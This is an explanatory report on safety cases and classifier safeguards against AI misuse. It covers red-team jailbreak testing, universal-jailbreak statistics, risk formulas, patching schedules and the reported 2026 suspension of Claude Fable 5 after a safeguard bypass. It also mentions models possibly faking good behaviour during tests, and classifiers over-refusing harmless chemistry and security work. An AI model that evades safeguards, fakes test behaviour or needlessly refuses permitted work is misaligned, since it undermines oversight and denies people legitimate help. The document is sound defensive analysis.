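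Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's next designs. One reads the answer together with the question, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The final design adds a probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious conversations to a second classifier. The table counts weaknesses that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

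| Design | Weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure, but the gain in resistance is less certain. If the final design were no stronger than the first, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing. But experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe.

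Engineers can multiply the failure rates of such layers, as in the earlier two-filter calculation, only if they can show that the layers fail independently. Sharma and colleagues found that 14% of a sample of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% after they added an input classifier, and 0.5% after they also added an output classifier. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that remained. This is good evidence that it helps, but it does not show independence, which would require knowing how often the output classifier fails on its own.

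Cunningham and colleagues compared the classifiers' scores on recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, so combining them was more effective. But the recorded attacks were not aimed at this combination, and the developers trained both parts on similar data. The probe also depends on the internal activity of the model that the attacker is manipulating. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can feasibly validate complete independence between such components, and that the case for independence is especially weak for safeguards inside a model.

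Fixing each weakness as it appears may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and the second has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, developers will have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Repairing that 1% would barely change the second system's failure rate and would leave about 99,000 faults for an attacker to look for.

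Classifiers are therefore worth adding at the reactor because they may reduce the number of bad requests that reach the limiter, but the safety calculation should assume no risk reduction from them.

### When the information is the harm

The limiter works because the assistant can damage the reactor only through a number that conventional software can check. If somebody asks a model for help with a weapon, the answer itself is the dangerous output. Any physical steps happen later, in a place the developer does not control, so the developer cannot put a similar limiter between the answer and the harm. The developer also cannot take back the information once someone has read it.

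The safeguard then has to judge what the text means and how somebody might use it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that rewrites an essay. The safeguard may be unable to tell whether the user is improving their English or hiding plagiarism, because the request could be identical. They conclude that general rules built into such a safeguard cannot provide assured protection, because it needs an accurate picture of the world and of the user's situation.

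The same problem has higher stakes in chemistry, where a student and a poisoner may ask similar questions. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers' false refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Even when the average refusal rate is 0.05%, the rate can therefore be much higher for the people who most need technical answers.

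If an agent runs harmful code itself, its owner can limit the damage by confining the agent to a computer with no outside connections. That boundary does not help if the agent gives the code to a user, who can run it elsewhere.

The limiter would have no effect if an operator asked the reactor's assistant about weapons, and only the developer's safeguards could prevent a harmful answer. The plant could remove this risk by replacing the text box with the form of 200 permitted requests, but the schools and law firms that buy the same model need the text box.

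## Safety cases for safeguards against misuse

A developer that sells a general-purpose model to schools and law firms has to let users type any request, so it can't argue that harmful requests are impossible. It can try to show that its safeguards make serious misuse rare enough to accept. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out such an argument for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant.

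The argument takes its numerical limit on risk from functional safety, along with the practice of breaking a main claim into smaller ones. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier framework that Clymer helped to write, took its structure from failure mode and effects analysis. The description of the attacker and the use of testers who change tactics as they learn come from security.

### The claim and the attacker

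The main claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold T, in units such as deaths or financial damage per year. A developer that describes its risk levels only in words first has to turn one of them into a number. The hypothetical developer can't use the simpler argument that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, because tests have already shown that, without safeguards, the model could help someone cause large-scale harm.

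Three claims support the main one:

1. The assistant could push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. It will not do so as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
3. The safeguards will stay in place.

The first claim leaves out many attackers. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign would not fit this description. The evidence for leaving out such groups is expert judgement about capability test results. Leaving them out may be reasonable for a weapon that specialists already know how to make, but not in a field where the model also helps experts.

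The safeguards include refusal training, identity checks, account bans, and classifiers that screen requests and answers. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it knows about.

### Testers who stand in for novices

To support the second claim, the developer has to measure how much the safeguards delay a novice. Threat specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route, and keep it from the people who build the safeguards. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The result for each tester is a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

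Clymer and colleagues want any error in these curves to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them may own shares in the company. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, and can search the internet and black markets with a budget of their own. They can also attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real novice would need answers in a useful order.

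The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban testers, but tells them when it would have and adds a penalty to their recorded time for each ban. A second team measures the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If each new account takes ten hours to get, a tester who spent six hours on a request and would have lost two accounts has a recorded time of 26 hours. Experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

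The test also needs a different patching schedule. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next daily patch, but experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. The developer therefore patches after every three successful answers or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The developer must also show that the model behaves the same way in testing as it will in use. Part of the evidence is that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Developers would need to check this again for each more capable model.

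### From effort to expected harm

The next step turns the testers' hours into an estimate of damage. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) the probability of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

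Experts estimate p(t) without the assistant. With the help of capability tests, they also estimate p_pre(t), the success curve for somebody who uses the assistant with no safeguards. The red team's results then stretch this second curve in time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. In words, a novice who faces safeguards reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. Some will give up first.

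Clymer and colleagues print no values for a, D or the curves, and refer readers to an interactive website for the settings they used. In an example with invented figures, novices make ten attempts a year and spend an average of 50 days on each, and a success causes £100 million of damage. The chance of success grows steadily with each day of effort, and the safeguards add three days of evasion to every day of useful work.

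| | Chance of success per day of effort | Average chance per attempt | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.05 | £5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5 | £50 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.025% | 1.25% | 0.125 | £12.5 million |

The uplift is £45 million a year without safeguards and £7.5 million with them. If T were £10 million, the developer could release only the safeguarded version.

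The decision is sensitive to numbers that testing the model cannot provide. If novices spent 100 days on average, twice as long as assumed, the uplift would double to £15 million and the safeguarded version would fail, even with the same red-team results.

The formula can also give an impossible answer. If every day of useful work required 19 days of evasion, it would put the expected damage at £2.5 million, less than without the assistant. In reality a novice would then work without the assistant, so the developer should not let the estimated uplift fall below zero.

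As with the reactor, the calculation uses how often somebody tests the protection, how likely it is to fail and how bad the result would be. But here the probability of failure depends on the attacker's effort, as Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993.

### Assumptions behind the result

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say some are false, but that a developer can choose the numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. The right-hand column gives one way each assumption could lead to understating the risk instead.

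| Assumption | How it could understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | A more capable model could shorten the work |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | News of a jailbreak could attract more people |
| Each attempt is independent | One shared jailbreak could help many people at once |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It could also make a successful attack more damaging |
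| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They could switch to requests that the safeguards treat less strictly |
| Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more | Software that acts on the answers automatically could use far more |

The fourth and sixth assumptions seem most likely to change as AI models get better at carrying out tasks themselves. Choosing cautious numbers also has a drawback, because a risk model that always predicts disaster would burden developers and lead people to ignore its warnings.

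### If the safeguards suddenly fail

Somebody might publish a universal jailbreak the day after release. To see how quickly the risk would rise, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which novices begin at random times and a jailbreak removes all protection on a chosen day. Novices already partway through keep their progress, then advance at the unprotected rate. In the example, the risk took three months to exceed T. The developer has committed to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month, so it seems to have enough time.

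But the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's one month begins only when it notices the danger. If attackers kept the jailbreak to themselves for more than two months, the three months would end before the developer's one month did.

With the invented figures, a complete failure would raise the expected damage from £12.5 million to £50 million a year, or by about £3.1 million for each month it lasted. The monthly figure overstates the harm in the first month, because most novices would not have had time to benefit. It would be too low if publicity attracted many new novices. No monthly procedure would help if a jailbreak let somebody cause the harm within days, a case that Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

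The third claim, that the safeguards will stay in place, has little support. The evidence is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That judgement relies on a separate security argument, because an outsider who stole the model could run it without any safeguards. It also does not cover the developer, which may want to loosen a filter that annoys customers or costs too much to run.

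### Cases that expect attacks to succeed

*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach a year earlier, without a threshold or an estimate of harm. It defines an attack as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend. This definition suits a safety engineer better than one based on motive, because it could cover an honest operator's typing mistake as well as a saboteur's request.

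Safeguards against misuse can be arranged in five layers: the interface, input filters, the model's training, output filters, and precautions after the model answers, such as running generated code in isolation. A sixth layer covers managing the other five as new attacks appear, and it includes the assurance case.

Two worked examples show how the argument depends on the task. If a model translates programs from one programming language to another, engineers can test whether the new program does the same job as the original and scan it for known weaknesses. They have only weaker tools for ordinary language, such as a filter that looks for improbable text. Each case also records "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. A developer might add a filter, record the filter's weaknesses, and then add a measure against those.

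Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed, so they judge a case by how well the developer deals with them. A developer could use this approach for many tasks without guessing how many people will attack. But unlike the threshold T, it doesn't specify when the developer should withdraw the model. A developer could combine the two, for instance by listing as a defeater in the misuse case that attackers are sharing a jailbreak the red team has not found.

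### Objections from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They work at the University of York, a centre of research on conventional safety cases. They mainly object that AI developers write the case after building the model, to justify releasing it. Aircraft engineers base their case on decisions made throughout the design, not just on tests such as those of engines against bird strikes, and they keep it up to date until the aircraft is scrapped.

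The misuse case answers half of this objection, because Clymer and colleagues keep testing after release and treat a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a single certificate. But they start from a model that is already dangerous. They discuss removing dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix, where they say it may not work because much of that knowledge also has legitimate uses. A safety engineer would first ask whether the hazard could be eliminated. In the example Feakins and colleagues work through, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the training data is too large for developers to remove every relevant text. They therefore train the model to refuse, add further protection where that falls short, and name somebody who accepts the remaining risk.

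They also recommend hazard logs, which record each known hazard and what the organisation is doing about it. The misuse case needs one because its first claim is that only one route to harm matters. The red team's requests all concern that route, so if a second route opened, continuous testing could still show a low risk.

Another difference is that British law expects the owner of a risk to reduce it until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit, so a figure below T would not be enough if a cheap improvement were available. Clymer and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect developers to make such improvements anyway, but the safety case does not require them.

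A more technical complaint is that one safety case about cyberattacks supports a claim directly with evidence, without the argument that should connect them. The misuse case has a similar weakness, because in at least five places its only evidence is expert assessment. This is acceptable in an outline, but a real case would have to explain who the experts were, what they considered and how much they disagreed.

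Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that these cases examine a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting. They want the argument about a model to be one part of a larger safety case for the system that uses it. The reactor's owner would need that larger case because good results on weapons requests give no assurance about the reactor's set points.

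Some doubts apply to safety cases in every industry. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, but critics say there is still no robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 found that a safety case can become paperwork that contributes little to safety.

Ryan Greenblatt, writing on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries that researchers who write a safety case to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. A reader replied that the same people would be unlikely to reveal more dangers if the document were called a "risk report". Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism fits cases written at the end of development, since engineers who collect evidence from the start have less reason to defend a finished product. The misuse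 case includes payments to testers who succeed, to guard against bias, but has no comparable measure for the people who write it.

### Testers, crowds and rare disasters

A red team's past results don't reliably show what attackers will do next. The testers are more skilled than most novices, which makes the estimate cautious. But novices can also copy published jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues let the testers search for these online and have them continue testing after release. Their argument then depends less on predicting what attackers will do and more on finding each weakness soon after attackers do.

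Outsiders have an advantage over the paid testers in finding jailbreaks first. If the testers spent 2,000 hours a month looking and outsiders spent 20,000, with equal skill, the outsiders would find any given weakness first about 91% of the time. Most outsiders probably mean no harm, and a bounty may persuade some to report what they find, so the bounty matters at least as much as the paid team.

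The record of actual harm is not enough to answer the question either. With the invented figures, the chance of a year without successful misuse is 88% with safeguards and 60% without them, so a first year without successful misuse would be only weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

Expected damage also does not show how the damage is distributed. It is the same whether or not attempts succeed independently, provided each has the same chance of success. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in one year is less than one in ten million. If instead nearly all the danger comes from leaked jailbreaks, and once in 40 years a leak leads to five successes, the average is still 0.125 successes a year, but the chance of five in one year is 2.5%. Emergency services and insurers would find the second situation much harder to handle.

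A developer could deal with this by setting a second threshold for the probability of a very large loss. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports both kinds of figure. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters considered a scenario in which AI enabled many moderately skilled people to write elite exploits. Their median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. These are opinions about a hypothetical scenario, but they show that specialists can estimate the two quantities separately.

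### Patching and retesting

Functional safety engineers are wary of quick changes. They normally work out what a change could affect and repeat the relevant tests before the system goes back into service. The British study of control-system incidents supports this caution, because it found that changes after commissioning were a common cause of those incidents. Security engineers worry more about delay, because attackers can use a known weakness until someone fixes it.

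Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that once engineers have validated a conventional system, its safety case changes little until the next design change. The safety case for an assistant that its developer retrains every 24 hours never becomes that stable. A team of 20 working eight-hour days would need about 11 working days, or 15 calendar days, to repeat the 1,736-hour search for jailbreaks in Anthropic's latest classifier design, and the developer would have retrained the assistant about 15 times before they finished.

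The misuse case partly addresses this problem by testing the patching along with the other safeguards. The evidence then covers a system that changes daily rather than one fixed version. This is reasonable if each patch only removes a weakness. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues are less confident, and want the assurance case to record the errors and vulnerabilities of each patch. They also say that further training of the model would require new evidence about its protection. By that standard, the daily retraining would require new evidence every day.

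A patch may also block innocent users. The misuse case covers only harm from misuse, so a filter that refused every request would easily satisfy it. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues leave open whether a wrongly refused request should count as an incident. At the reactor it should, because refusing urgent cooling requests is dangerous.

Developers could reduce the conflict by handling changes to separate filters differently from changes to the model itself. They could add a filter within hours, after a short set of tests that includes legitimate urgent requests. They could keep model changes for scheduled releases, with a full search for jailbreaks. They should also complete the full search before loosening any safeguard.

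Lee and colleagues also point out that a supplier may change its model without notice. The reactor's owner could ask for a contract that requires advance notice, and repeat its own tests of set-point requests whenever the version number changes.

### Monitoring after release

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the misuse case, emphasises a continuous signal of risk because new jailbreaks will appear and more people will try them. The signal could come from paid testers or a bounty. If the risk estimate approaches T, the developer strengthens the safeguards and, if that fails, restricts access. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practising this response before release.

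For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. It also invites researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses. It designed the classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests, as well as many low-risk ones as a margin of safety. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

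The high-risk group includes security assessments of industrial control systems and of safety instrumented systems, the equipment that Triton attacked. A plant that wanted to use the model to check its own shutdown system would therefore probably get a refusal. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

The company has also drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score four things:

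- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, no fix is likely soon. The scale would help a developer decide which reports to deal with first. However, the accompanying explanation doesn't include a deadline for a fix or a level at which Anthropic would withdraw a model, whereas a plant's procedures would normally include both.

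The score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single report, but if several companies release equally capable models, each can say that its own jailbreak adds little to what the others offer, even while the total risk grows. The uplift calculation has the same limitation if its baseline includes rival models.

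### The suspension of Fable 5

A reported safeguard failure led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on 12 June, with immediate effect. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals but could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

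*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) links the controls to national security concerns about the models' cybersecurity safeguards. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that somebody had found a way past the safeguards, that the weaknesses it exposed were limited and also present in other models, and that Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. If this account is right, the bypass would probably have scored low for breadth on Anthropic's later scale. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

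The misuse case would not have predicted these events. It assumes that the developer decides when to restrict access by comparing estimated risk with a threshold it has chosen. Here a government made the decision, and nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be to justify restricting access. The misuse case also treats identity checks as a safeguard. Checking nationality is different from stopping a banned user from returning, but the suspension shows that a large developer may be unable to restrict access selectively at short notice.

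The Decoder reported that Anthropic's fix was a new filter trained to block these requests, and that the filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often.
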